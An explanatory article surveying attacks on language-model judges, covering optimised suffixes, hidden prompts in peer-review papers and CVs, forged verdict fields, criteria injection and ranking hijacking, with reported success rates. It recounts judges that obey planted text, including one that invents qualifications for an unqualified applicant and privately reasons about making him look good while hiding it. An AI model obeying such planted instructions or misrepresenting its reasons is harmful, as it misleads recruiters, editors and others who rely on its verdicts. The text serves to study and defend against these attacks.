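# Justification manipulation and rubric drift in language-model judges

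## What does a language-model judge do, and how can its reasoning fail?

A language-model judge is a large language model used to assess text. It may pick the better of two chatbot answers or decide whether a software agent finished its task. Human annotation is slow and expensive, and many older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor guide to whether the answer did what the user wanted. Developers therefore began using language-model judges widely in 2023. In early tests GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

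A language-model judge is given a task, a rubric and a candidate. The task is the question or assignment. The rubric is a written list of criteria, with their scales and sometimes their weights. The candidate is the answer, document or record of an agent's actions that the judge evaluates. The judge usually writes a justification, which gives its reasons, and a verdict, which is a score, a label or a choice of winner.

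Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judge's evaluation as R = P_θ(X_n, C). P_θ is the language model with parameters θ, X_n is the set of n samples to assess, C is the evaluation context, and R is the output, which can include a written rationale. C includes the rubric, along with the instructions and any worked examples. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, give the rubric its own term. They define the judge as a function of a prompt and two responses, given a rubric, with the model's parameters fixed. Their notation makes clear that someone can change the verdicts by rewording only the rubric.

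### One candidate or two

When n is 1, judging is pointwise, and the judge gives the candidate an absolute score or label. When n is 2, it is pairwise, and the judge chooses between two candidates for the same task. In the strictest pairwise form, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adopts, the judge cannot declare a tie. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences for alignment, and pointwise judging with work that needs calibrated absolute scores, such as rubric-based grading and feedback to students.

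A judge's scores for individual answers can contradict its own pairwise comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges score each answer twice on its own, then checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the head-to-head comparison. Inconsistency was widespread, and even the more consistent leading models did poorly on the hard items. The paper suggests that a judge scoring a single answer relies on a badly calibrated internal scale, while a pair gives it something to compare against. A verdict therefore depends partly on how the question is put, even without tampering.

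### Where judges are at work

Language-model judges are most visibly used in benchmarks such as Arena-Hard Auto, which ranks models by their answers to 500 difficult user queries. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues ran it with a rubric of five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge rates answer A against answer B on each criterion with a brief justification, considers how much each criterion should count in the query's domain, and then chooses one of five labels, from a strong win for A to a strong win for B. Its instructions are to default to a tie when uncertain and to keep the criteria separate.

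Judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces answers, and training pushes it towards those that score well. An answer key can be used to score mathematics, but creative writing has no key, so a judge scores it instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used mainly pointwise judges, which give each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9. To calculate the reward, they multiplied each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it and summed the results, which made the reward finer than the printed score. They preferred pointwise scores because pointwise scoring takes fewer judge calls. Their training method samples eight answers to each instruction, which takes eight calls to score individually but 28 to compare in pairs.

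Language models are also used for screening, for instance of job applications, and for scientific peer review. The 2026 AAAI conference added a language-model reviewer to its panel, with what Feuer and colleagues call mixed results. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with over 24,000 papers, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under a total ban on language models admitted to using one, though some may have used it only to polish their prose. Authors have noticed that reviewers use models, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November that prompts aimed at AI reviewers had reached published papers. Even without such prompts, authors can influence the ratings. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that rewording the abstract without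 changing the science raised the acceptance ratings of Gemini 3 Flash reviewers by 1.31 points on a ten-point scale.

### Why the written reasons matter

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A language-model judge receives a task t, a rubric r and a candidate c, and produces a justification j and a verdict v. If it gives its reasons first, it draws j from the distribution p(j | t, r, c) and then draws v from p(v | t, r, c, j). Both distributions depend on c, so the candidate can influence the verdict both directly and through the justification.

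If the judge gives its verdict first, the second route disappears, but the reasons can no longer help the judge reach the verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* against the templates then in common use, which asked for scores before an explanation. They tested it on 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT, one from a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, and human labels for the winner. Asking for the reasons first raised GPT-4's accuracy from 52.7% to 56.5% and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%. The sample is small and the models are old, but later experiments in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had a similar result. Judges were less consistent on both easy and hard items when they had to give a verdict with no explanation.

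The justification therefore affects the verdict, so anyone who can alter the justification can influence the verdict. How much is an empirical question. The verdict depends statistically on the justification but need not follow from it logically, and a judge can write three paragraphs of criticism and then award full marks. The question matters more for reasoning judges, which produce a long chain of thought before the verdict, than for the non-reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues, which output only the score. A long chain gives the judge more room to check a candidate's claims, but it can also let those claims influence more of the reasoning.

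The rubric shares one context with the candidate and the half-written justification, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it outweighs them. Wang and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem. Their prompt told the judge not to let the order of the two answers affect its decision, but swapping the order still changed GPT-4's result on 37 of the 80 questions and ChatGPT's on 66.

Prompt injection deliberately exploits the same weakness. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to applications that combine the developer's instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as though a firm boundary separated them. The injection is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process.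 In the post's example, the model is a judge that scores CVs for a recruiter, and one applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers solved a similar problem in databases because a database engine can handle commands and data separately. David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark which passages are data. These measures help, but the model still has no built-in separation between the two.

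### Manipulation and drift

Justification manipulation happens when content in the candidate changes the judge's written reasons, and through them the verdict. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) introduced the term for a specific attack that adds an optimised string to one answer. The string makes words such as "coherent" and "accurate" more likely in the judge's reasons and words such as "irrelevant" less likely, and it is also meant to make the judge choose that answer. In the wider sense, justification manipulation can happen without optimisation or any instruction to the judge, for example when the candidate includes a false statement about itself.

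Rubric drift is a gap between the standards a judge applies and the standards its rubric was meant to set. No attacker is necessary, and the gap can open in three ways:

- The judge departs from a fixed rubric, as when its overall verdicts do not follow from its own scores on the criteria, a pattern that Feuer and colleagues measured.
- The judge fills a gap in the rubric, which Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call silent value completion: it names a winner although the criteria conflict and the rubric never settles how to trade them off, and it does not state the assumption it added.
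- An edit to the rubric moves the judge, even though the new wording looks like a harmless clarification and the judge still does well on the benchmark used to check it.

Ding and colleagues distinguish such edits from the "criteria drift" described in earlier research. Criteria drift helps explain why evaluators' judgements can vary even when the model they evaluate has not changed.

People who audit a judge mostly read its justifications, and a fluent justification can hide any of these faults. A judge that departs from its rubric can still mention every criterion. A judge that fills a gap in the rubric can give sound reasons for preferring a thorough answer to a short one, and the reader may never notice that the rubric didn't rank thoroughness above brevity. An edit to the rubric is even harder to detect this way, because the judge's reasons match the edited rubric perfectly.

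### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are made up. A question asks at what temperature water boils at sea level and why it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The candidate answers that water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air there is colder. The temperature is right, but the actual cause is lower air pressure. The rubric scores accuracy, completeness and concision from 0 to 10, weights them 60%, 20% and 20%, and sets the pass mark at 7.

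A sound judge writes that the answer covers both parts briefly but gets the cause wrong. It awards 4 for accuracy and 10 for each of the other two criteria. The weighted total is 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.4, and the answer fails.

Now the candidate adds a sentence saying that a physics teacher has checked this explanation and found it correct. Under the rubric, that sentence can only lower the concision score. But the judge writes that the explanation, "verified by a teacher", identifies the cause correctly, and it gives 9 for accuracy, 10 for completeness and 9 for concision. The total is 9.2, a comfortable pass. This is justification manipulation, in which the added text leads the judge to write a false reason and the high score then follows logically from that reason.

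With the self-praise removed again, the judge scores the criteria correctly at 4, 10 and 10, but it also mentions the answer's professional tone and gives an overall score of 7.5. No criterion covers tone, and recalculating the total from the rubric gives 6.4, which is 1.1 points lower. If the tone had instead raised the accuracy score to 6, the total would be 7.6 and the arithmetic would be correct, so only a reader who knew some physics could tell that the accuracy score was wrong.

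Small changes to the rubric produce the other kinds of drift. If the weights are deleted and the judge counts the criteria equally without saying so, scores of 4, 10 and 10 average 8, which is a pass even though nobody decided that the weights should be equal. If the first criterion is reworded as "accurate and professionally expressed", the judge can award its 6 while following the rubric exactly.

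Self-praise this crude may well backfire on a current judge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested incorrect answers with an added "evaluator note" that said the answer had been verified. The accuracy of one judge, Haiku, rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, which suggests that it took the note as evidence against the answer. Fake citations worked better, changing roughly 30% of verdicts for every judge of this type in the study, including Opus with extended thinking.

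### Counting the failures

Researchers report these effects with several measures that sound alike but have different denominators, so their values can differ widely. In another invented example, a judge sees 100 bad candidates, wrongly passes 20 and correctly fails 80. Someone then tampers with all 100. The 20 still pass, and so do 24 of the 80 that had failed.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
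|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Bad candidates that pass, out of all bad candidates | 20% before, 44% after |
| Absolute change in that rate | Rate after minus rate before | 24 points |
| Relative change in that rate | Absolute change divided by the rate before | 120% |
| Judgment flip rate | Correctly failed candidates that pass after tampering, out of all correctly failed ones | 30% |
| Attack success rate | Attempts that change the verdict as the attacker wants, out of all attempts | 24% |

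The attack success rate in the table uses Maloyan and colleagues' formula. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) defines the judgment flip rate and both changes in the false positive rate, and its results show why the starting rate matters. Rewriting the agent's reasoning raised the false positive rate by 7.5 percentage points for the judge o4-mini and 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4. The relative increases were 117% and 50%, because o4-mini had passed far fewer failures before the reasoning was rewritten.

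Attack success rates also depend on which cases are counted. The strongest attack in the study by Gal succeeded about 38% of the time overall, but more than half the time when the AI review had first suggested rejection. Selecting cases by the judge's first verdict can hide changes in the other direction. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports a harmful flip rate, which counts only verdicts that were correct before the judge saw a misleading cue. For Sonnet 4.6, the cue made 78 correct verdicts wrong and 81 wrong verdicts correct, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 74.7% to 75.1%. The study's most striking figure, a 77% flip rate for the judge Qwen3-235B on one dataset, comes from 36 flips in 47 items.

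## How can text added to a candidate rewrite the judge's justification?

An attacker who controls only the candidate can influence the judge by adding text to the candidate. One method is to search by computer for a string of tokens that shifts the judge's output, whether or not the string makes sense to a person. Researchers have tested these optimised strings mainly on small open models. Another method is to write an instruction in plain language and hide it where human readers won't look. This takes no technical skill, and authors have already done it in scientific papers.

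### Attacking the verdict and attacking the reasons

Maloyan and colleagues studied pairwise judging. In their setup the judge sees a question x and two answers, a and b, and the attacker adds a suffix δ to answer b. Their Comparative Undermining Attack aims directly at the verdict. It looks for the suffix that maximises

P(B | x, a, b⊕δ) − P(A | x, a, b⊕δ)

where b⊕δ is answer b with the suffix attached, and A and B are the verdicts that name each answer the winner.

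The Justification Manipulation Attack maximises a longer expression:

Σ_{t∈W⁺} P(t ∈ j | x, a, b⊕δ) − Σ_{t∈W⁻} P(t ∈ j | x, a, b⊕δ) + P(B | x, a, b⊕δ)

Here j is the justification, W⁺ is a set of favourable words and W⁻ is a set of unfavourable ones. The first sum adds up the probability that each favourable word appears in the justification, and the second does the same for the unfavourable words. The third term is the probability of the target verdict. The formula doesn't account for which answer the words describe, so the total rises by the same amount whether the judge calls answer a or answer b "accurate".

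Maloyan and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient search to find the suffix. Zou and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 to make chatbots produce content they would normally refuse to write. The search starts from a random suffix of fixed length. For each position, it uses the gradient of the objective with respect to the current token to estimate how much each possible replacement would help. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes small changes, and tokens can only be swapped whole. The search therefore shortlists promising swaps, runs the judge on a sample of them and keeps the one that improves the objective most. It repeats this for a set number of rounds or until it stops making progress.

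The test data came from MT-Bench Human Judgments, a collection of questions with two chatbot answers each and a human choice of winner. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Falcon3-3B-Instruct, two open models with 3 billion parameters each. The percentages below are the share of all attack attempts that succeeded.

| Text added to the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |
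| Successful suffixes with their tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Handwritten instruction to choose this answer | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Justification Manipulation Attack | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver, an earlier optimised attack | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Comparative Undermining Attack | 31.2% | 32.4% |

Random text almost never changed the verdict, so extra length does not explain the attacks' success. Shuffling the tokens of suffixes that had already succeeded removed nearly all their effect, so token order mattered a great deal. The justification attack succeeded about three times as often as a handwritten instruction and about half as often as the attack on the verdict.

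### Why better reasons may leave the verdict unchanged

Maloyan and colleagues think the verdict attack did better because its objective is simpler and more direct. For an invented example of how that could happen, suppose that without a suffix the probabilities of the favourable words add up to 0.9, those of the unfavourable words add up to 0.6, and the judge gives the target answer a 0.30 chance of winning. The justification attack's objective is then 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.6.

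The search finds a suffix that raises the favourable total to 1.4, cuts the unfavourable total to 0.2 and raises the target's chance of being chosen to 0.45. The attack's objective rises from 0.60 to 1.4 − 0.2 + 0.45 = 1.65. Of that 1.05 gain, 0.90 comes from the two word totals and only 0.15 from the target's chance of being chosen. The judge still prefers the other answer, which has a 0.55 chance.

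A different suffix might leave the words as they were but raise the target's chance to 0.55, enough to win. The justification attack would score this suffix at 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.55 = 0.85 and discard it in favour of the one that scored 1.65. The verdict attack would rank the new suffix higher, at +0.10 against −0.10. Its objective is positive exactly when the target answer is ahead, so increasing it always brings the judge closer to a changed verdict.

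The verdict may also depend only weakly on the justification, in which case even a perfect attack on the justification would often leave the verdict unchanged and count as a failure. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because Maloyan and colleagues counted changed verdicts and did not report how the justifications changed. Their 15–17% therefore doesn't estimate how often the attack rewrote the justification. That rate could be much higher, and a judge could give a correct verdict with a corrupted justification.

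The results also call for caution because the study's judges had 3 billion parameters and were far weaker than the ones companies now use. The study also didn't swap the order of the answers, although judges often favour answers in a particular position. The success rates might differ if the attacked answer came first, though position bias can't explain the gap between the optimised suffixes and random text.

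The paper also describes the search as effective with "black-box" access, which requires only the judge's output probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with its use of gradients, since calculating them normally requires the model's weights. The paper's discussion says that the verdict attack works best with white-box or good grey-box access. Someone attacking a closed commercial judge would have to use a search that needs no gradients, or optimise the text on another model and hope that it transfers.

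### Reusable phrases and transfer between judges

Two attacks from 2024 were designed to work more generally. One of them, JudgeDeceiver, by Shi and colleagues, optimises a string against a range of stand-in competing answers, so that the judge should pick the attacker's answer whatever the real competitor is. Its objective favours strings that make the desired verdict more likely, puts extra weight on the token that names the winner, and penalises strings that are too improbable as text, since a filter might catch those. According to Maloyan and colleagues, JudgeDeceiver takes less computation to use than their own verdict attack because it doesn't need a new search for every case.

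Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for universal phrases, a few words long, that would raise the score of any text. They built each phrase one word at a time from an English word list, each time adding the word that raised the average score most. This simple method worked better for them than greedy coordinate gradient search. They developed the phrases on FlanT5-xl, a 3-billion-parameter model, using 40 summaries and 24 dialogue replies.

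Adding a four-word phrase raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for dialogue replies. Pairwise judging was much less affected. With phrases that Raina and colleagues optimised specifically for comparison, an attacked text's average chance of winning rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%. They suggest that when a judge scores one text, a phrase can create unfamiliar input that happens to produce high scores, whereas in a comparison the phrase has to work against every possible competitor.

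That explanation fits the success of the Comparative Undermining Attack, which changed over 30% of pairwise verdicts. Its search had access to both answers and only had to beat one. Comparing answers may therefore protect a judge less when the attacker knows the competing answer, although job applicants and authors rarely know it.

Raina and colleagues then tried their scoring phrases on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Phrases aimed at dialogue continuity worked on all three. Those aimed at overall quality worked less well on the stronger models, and the results for summaries were mixed. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, possibly because longer ones were overfitted to FlanT5. These judges gave scores without written reasons, so the phrases must have affected the scores directly.

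Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, reported that their strongest attack succeeded in 72.3% of attempts on Gemma-3-27B and 73.8% on Gemma-3-4B. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines attack strings and keeps the ones that work, so it needs no gradients. A plain instruction succeeded 57.5% of the time on the 27B model and 66.7% on the 4B model. When they tried successful attacks from one model on others, between 50.5% and 62.6% worked again.

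These rates can't be compared with the 5% for handwritten instructions in the 3-billion-parameter study. Maloyan and Namiot tested different tasks and counted an attack as successful if it changed a score by at least two points or changed a pairwise verdict. Their definition doesn't require the score to go up, so it can include attacks that backfired. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the transfer figures and adds that attacks through the judge's system prompt were considerably more effective than attacks through the judged text. An outside author normally has no access to that prompt.

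Transfer also depends on whether judges share a weakness. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) studied attacks that change only an answer's style. Nearly every judge gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers with more italics, but their other preferences differed and sometimes conflicted. A rewrite that exploits length therefore has a better chance of working on an unknown judge than one fitted to a single judge's preferences. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on 10 judge models and found no model family that was consistently robust. The prompt also affects robustness; Al Masoud and colleagues cite a benchmark in which changing only the judge's prompt template shifted it by up to 40 percentage points.

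### What still works on current models

The best evidence on recent judges comes from *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models as safety judges, along with Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities and writes no text. Each attack used 100 harmful requests or 100 phishing emails. The reported success rate counts only cases that the judge had flagged before the attack, so it is closer to a judgment flip rate than to the share of all attempts that succeeded.

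Crude instructions added to a candidate now have little effect on the judge. Telling the judge to ignore its instructions, or adding an excuse such as a claim to be a researcher, got at most 6% of flagged harmful requests through. An effect of this size is hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency, because the language-model judges changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their decisions when Li and colleagues sent them the same input again.

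Forged verdicts were more effective on phishing emails than on harmful requests. Li and colleagues added fields that made it look as though an earlier check had cleared the email. The most effective combination of fields got 33% of flagged emails past GPT-6 Astra and 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8–11% for the GLM models. GPT-6 Astra had flagged only 64 of the 100 emails, so 33% is about 21 emails. On harmful requests, forged earlier verdicts got no more than 9% past any language-model judge. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a harmful request matches a listed hazard, while spotting phishing means weighing the sender, links, urgency and tone, and no single feature is decisive.

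The same combination got 29% of flagged phishing emails past Jev. Since Jev writes no justification, the forged verdict must have affected its decision directly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the GPT judges' justifications changed, and Li and colleagues measured only those judges' verdicts.

One added sentence had a larger effect. It asked only for a general explanation of why someone might make the harmful request, for a teaching slide. With this sentence added, GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had blocked before, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54%. Li and colleagues point out that the judge may be right to pass such a message, because explaining a motive does little harm. Whether the attack succeeded depends on what the assistant behind the judge would write, which they did not test.

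### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In peer review, editors and authors read the written strengths and weaknesses, so an instruction that changes them can do damage even if the score stays the same.

The practice became widely known in July 2025, when Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, using white text or tiny fonts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The hidden text in the other three manipulated the justification by dictating, in plain English, four strengths for the model to praise and four minor, easily fixed weaknesses for it to mention.

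Lin rejects some people's defence of hidden prompts as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI, because a neutral instruction would catch such reviewers just as well and every prompt in the sample favoured the authors. The count of 18 is a minimum, since authors can hide a prompt in the submitted version and remove it before making the paper public.

Lin found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers, but by November 2026 there was at least one. Retraction Watch reported that the journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* had published a paper with a hidden prompt in it. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, then retracted the paper. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis found a breach of its editorial policies. Retraction Watch also described a preprint in which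 Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, had found an instruction inside a figure, in tiny text exactly the same colour as the graph. The journal version did not contain the instruction. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a US plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompts in court filings and, once caught, had hidden more.

It is less clear how well the prompts in these papers work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one that had appeared in real preprints. The model ignored the request to leave out negative points, and its review would have been positive anyway. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. But *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written reviews, notes that the more carefully worded prompts written for *Publish to Perish* reliably changed the tone of reviews. Lin also cites an earlier experiment by Ye and colleagues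 in which injected text raised the average rating from 5.34 to 7.99, and the reviews agreed with the injected content up to 90% of the time.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, ran a larger test with ten models and 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. One added sentence called the paper good and asked for high scores and an emphasis on its strengths. The share of papers rated acceptable rose from 54% to 100% with GPT-5-mini and from 94% to 100% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human reviewers gave acceptable ratings 43% of the time. Many of the models already rated so many papers acceptable that a positive instruction could make little difference. The effect was clearer with a sentence asking for low scores, which took both of these models to 0%.

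Three open models, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, barely responded to either sentence. They also gave ratings that weren't on the conference's scale in 56–70% of their reviews. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. If so, these three may appear robust because they follow instructions poorly.

Keuper also looked at the written reviews, which most studies of these attacks do not. The method converts each passage into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the model's text is from human reviews of the same paper. The injected sentences hardly affected the summaries but did shift the lists of strengths and weaknesses. The positive sentence moved those lists closer to the human reviews, and the negative one moved them further away. Because distance from human reviews can't show whether any particular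 reason is false, this is evidence that the arguments changed but only indirect evidence that they got worse.

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models. The models scored papers from 0 to 5 on each of seven criteria and had to justify every score. The open models scored 200 documents, 30 of which were conference templates with no scientific content, and the commercial models scored 50. One attack raised Mistral Small's average total by almost 14 points out of 35. The largest increase in acceptances was 86% for an open model and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5's acceptance rate didn't change under any of the attacks. False claims of support often lowered scores. GPT-5's score fell by almost a point on average when the hidden text claimed that the research community had endorsed the paper. The main results measure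 scores and decisions, so they don't show how the judges justified the changed scores.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of this research, reports that hidden instructions have raised ratings and reduced the number of weaknesses listed in reviews. It also describes a move towards subtler methods that don't need an instruction. One example is the reworded abstracts in the study by Gal, which also raised GPT 5.4 Mini's ratings by 0.88 points out of ten, along with the AI reviewers' confidence and their scores for soundness and significance. The rewording took about five minutes and cost $1 for a ten-page paper. Searching for hidden text would not reveal it, and it is hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

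### Arguing for an unqualified applicant

Job applicants have been hiding white text in their CVs since screening software simply matched keywords. When a language model screens the CVs, the hidden text can change the justification that a recruiter reads. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026) shows this with three invented applicants for a data science job that required a PhD or master's degree and expert knowledge of Python and SQL. The strongest applicant had a PhD in computational linguistics, while the weakest had a business degree, basic SQL and work experience only as a supermarket cashier.

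Wirth tested a standard version and a reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B. With unaltered CVs, both recommended the applicant with the PhD. Wirth then hid an instruction in the CV of another applicant, a cashier, to select him and portray the others negatively. The instruction didn't suggest any arguments. Both versions complied but justified the choice differently.

The standard model invented evidence. It wrote that the cashier had worked with Python and data visualisation tools, which a recruiter could disprove by reading the CV. The reasoning model mostly used true facts but changed which qualities counted. It wrote that a native German speaker would fit in best at a company in Mannheim, and that the strongest applicant's research was too narrow. In its private reasoning, it wrote that it had to make the cashier look good and the others look bad, but the recommendation gave no sign of this.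 A recruiter who checked every fact would find much less to object to, because the fault was in weighting language and location over the required qualifications.

A second hidden instruction was to present specific weaknesses as strengths. The standard model did not follow the least plausible request, which was to praise a mediocre degree grade. The reasoning model did, but it also copied some of the instruction's wording into its recommendation, which described the cashier's basic SQL as having been "reframed as" something better. A careful reader could have spotted the manipulation from that phrase. Wirth describes the study as qualitative and did not measure how often any of this happens, so it shows that both kinds of false argument are possible but not which is more common.

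## What happens when a candidate brings its own criteria or its own reasoning?

An instruction to give full marks is fairly easy to recognise, because the judge would have to stop judging to follow it. A candidate can instead supply something the judge would normally produce itself, such as the grading criteria or the reasoning for a verdict. The judge then still evaluates the answer, but uses false criteria or reasoning to do so.

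### False rules in the candidate

*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) tested criteria injection, which places false decision rules in the candidate. An attack counted only if the judge's own instructions stayed the same, the added text did not order a label or a new task, and the final label changed. Suppose a spam email with no links includes a false notice that only emails with links count as spam. A filter that accepts the notice lets the email through. The filter is still checking for spam, and its conclusion follows from the false rule.

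To decide whether an email is spam, a language model often lists what makes an email spam, compares the email with that list and then gives a label, so the label depends partly on the list. The attack exploits this by putting a false list in the same form inside the email. The model may continue from that list instead of writing its own. In the notation used earlier, part of the candidate c then serves as the justification j.

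In the invented example about boiling water, the candidate could add a note saying that accuracy here refers only to the temperature. A judge that accepts the note writes, truthfully, that 100 °C is correct and awards 10 for accuracy. With 10 for completeness and 9 for concision, the total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. The justification's only flaw is that it applies a standard the rubric never set. Criteria injection is thus a form of justification manipulation that works by causing rubric drift.

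Liu, Tang and Tung attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three tasks with two labels each: spotting toxic comments, negative film reviews and spam. A larger model wrote the text added to each item. This text contained false rules and a worked check that applied them and reached the wrong label. The rules named features that often go with the correct label but that the item lacked. The success rates below are shares of the items Qwen3-4B had classified correctly before the attack.

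| Text added to the item | Toxic comments | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false rules and a worked check | 89.9% | 78.2% | 92.7% |
| One false rule and a worked check | 86.6% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Rules chosen without regard to the item, and a worked check | 68.5% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| False rules without a worked check | 61.6% | 35.3% | 59.2% |

Removing the worked check lowered success by 28 to 43 points. Liu, Tang and Tung conclude that the fabricated reasoning is a critical part of the attack. But the worked check ended with the wrong label, so removing it presumably also removed a stated answer for the model to copy. The bottom row is therefore the better measure of the effect of false rules alone. With only about 55 tokens of added text, the false rules still changed more than a third of correct labels on film reviews and about 60% on the other two tasks.

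Criteria injection is hard to stop because a model can refuse every command in the data and still accept a false definition. The Combined Attack, an older method, is meant to replace the model's task with the attacker's. On spam, it succeeded every time without a defence, but only 64.2% of the time once the prompt included an instruction designed to resist injection. The same defence lowered the success rate of criteria injection only from 92.7% to 86.9%. The contrast was larger on toxic comments, where the Combined Attack fell from 55.2% to 7.5% and criteria injection from 89.9% to 85.4%.

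Topic Attack, which gradually leads the model towards an injected instruction, was more successful than criteria injection on Qwen3-4B. It reached 100% success on all three tasks, whichever prompt-based defence was used. However, it needed about twice as much added text as criteria injection and was less reliable on the larger Gemma-3-27B, where its success on film reviews fell to 45.6% with the instruction defence. Criteria injection stayed above 93% in every test on that model.

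Liu, Tang and Tung also tested two defences that train a model to follow only the trusted part of its prompt. With one, StruQ, criteria injection still succeeded 47% to 59% of the time. With the other, SecAlign, it succeeded 15.2% of the time on toxic comments, 22.8% on film reviews and 55.3% on spam. So this kind of training can help against false criteria, even though its designers had injected commands in mind. Under SecAlign, Topic Attack succeeded 84.8% of the time on spam, more often than criteria injection.

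Someone monitoring whether the model is still doing its assigned task would notice little during criteria injection. In one test, Liu, Tang and Tung also told Gemma-3-27B to return its answer in a particular data format. It complied 98% of the time under criteria injection, but no more than 49% of the time under any of the attacks that tried to change its task. The attacker also doesn't need examples from the real system. False rules derived from 1,000 artificial emails changed 97.9% of Gemma's correct labels on real emails.

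Of the five models in the study, GPT-OSS-20B resisted the attack well on toxic comments and Qwen3-30B did so on film reviews, but every model had at least one task on which some version of the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Across the 15 combinations of model and task, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more vulnerable (r = 0.616). Liu, Tang and Tung suggest that models do well on easy tasks by relying on surface features, and that a false rule just replaces one shortcut with another. The correlation is consistent with this idea but supports it only weakly, because the 15 points come from only five models and three tasks.

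All these tasks have two possible labels. A judge that scores an essay on several written criteria can compare a false criterion with them, which might protect it. A false criterion could also shift one score slightly without changing the result, and a success rate based on changed labels would miss that.

### Redefining relevance in a ranking

Search systems use language models to rank passages by relevance to a query, and website owners want their pages ranked first. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two attacks on this ranking. Decision objective hijacking replaces the comparison with another task, finding a marker that the attacker has put in one passage. Decision criteria hijacking keeps the comparison but redefines relevance so that the marked passage counts as the most relevant. This second attack is closer to a command than the false rules in the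 spam experiment, because its rule effectively specifies which passage should win.

The passages came from TREC Deep Learning 2019, a benchmark of search queries with human relevance labels. Qian and colleagues attacked passages that the model had not preferred, then counted how often the attacked passage beat the other passage in a pair or ranked first in a list of four.

| Model | Pair, new task | Pair, new criterion | List, new task | List, new criterion |
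|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 26.8% | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4% | 95.1% | 52.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.1% | 91.6% | 45.3% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.0% | 100.0% | 59.3% | 99.9% |

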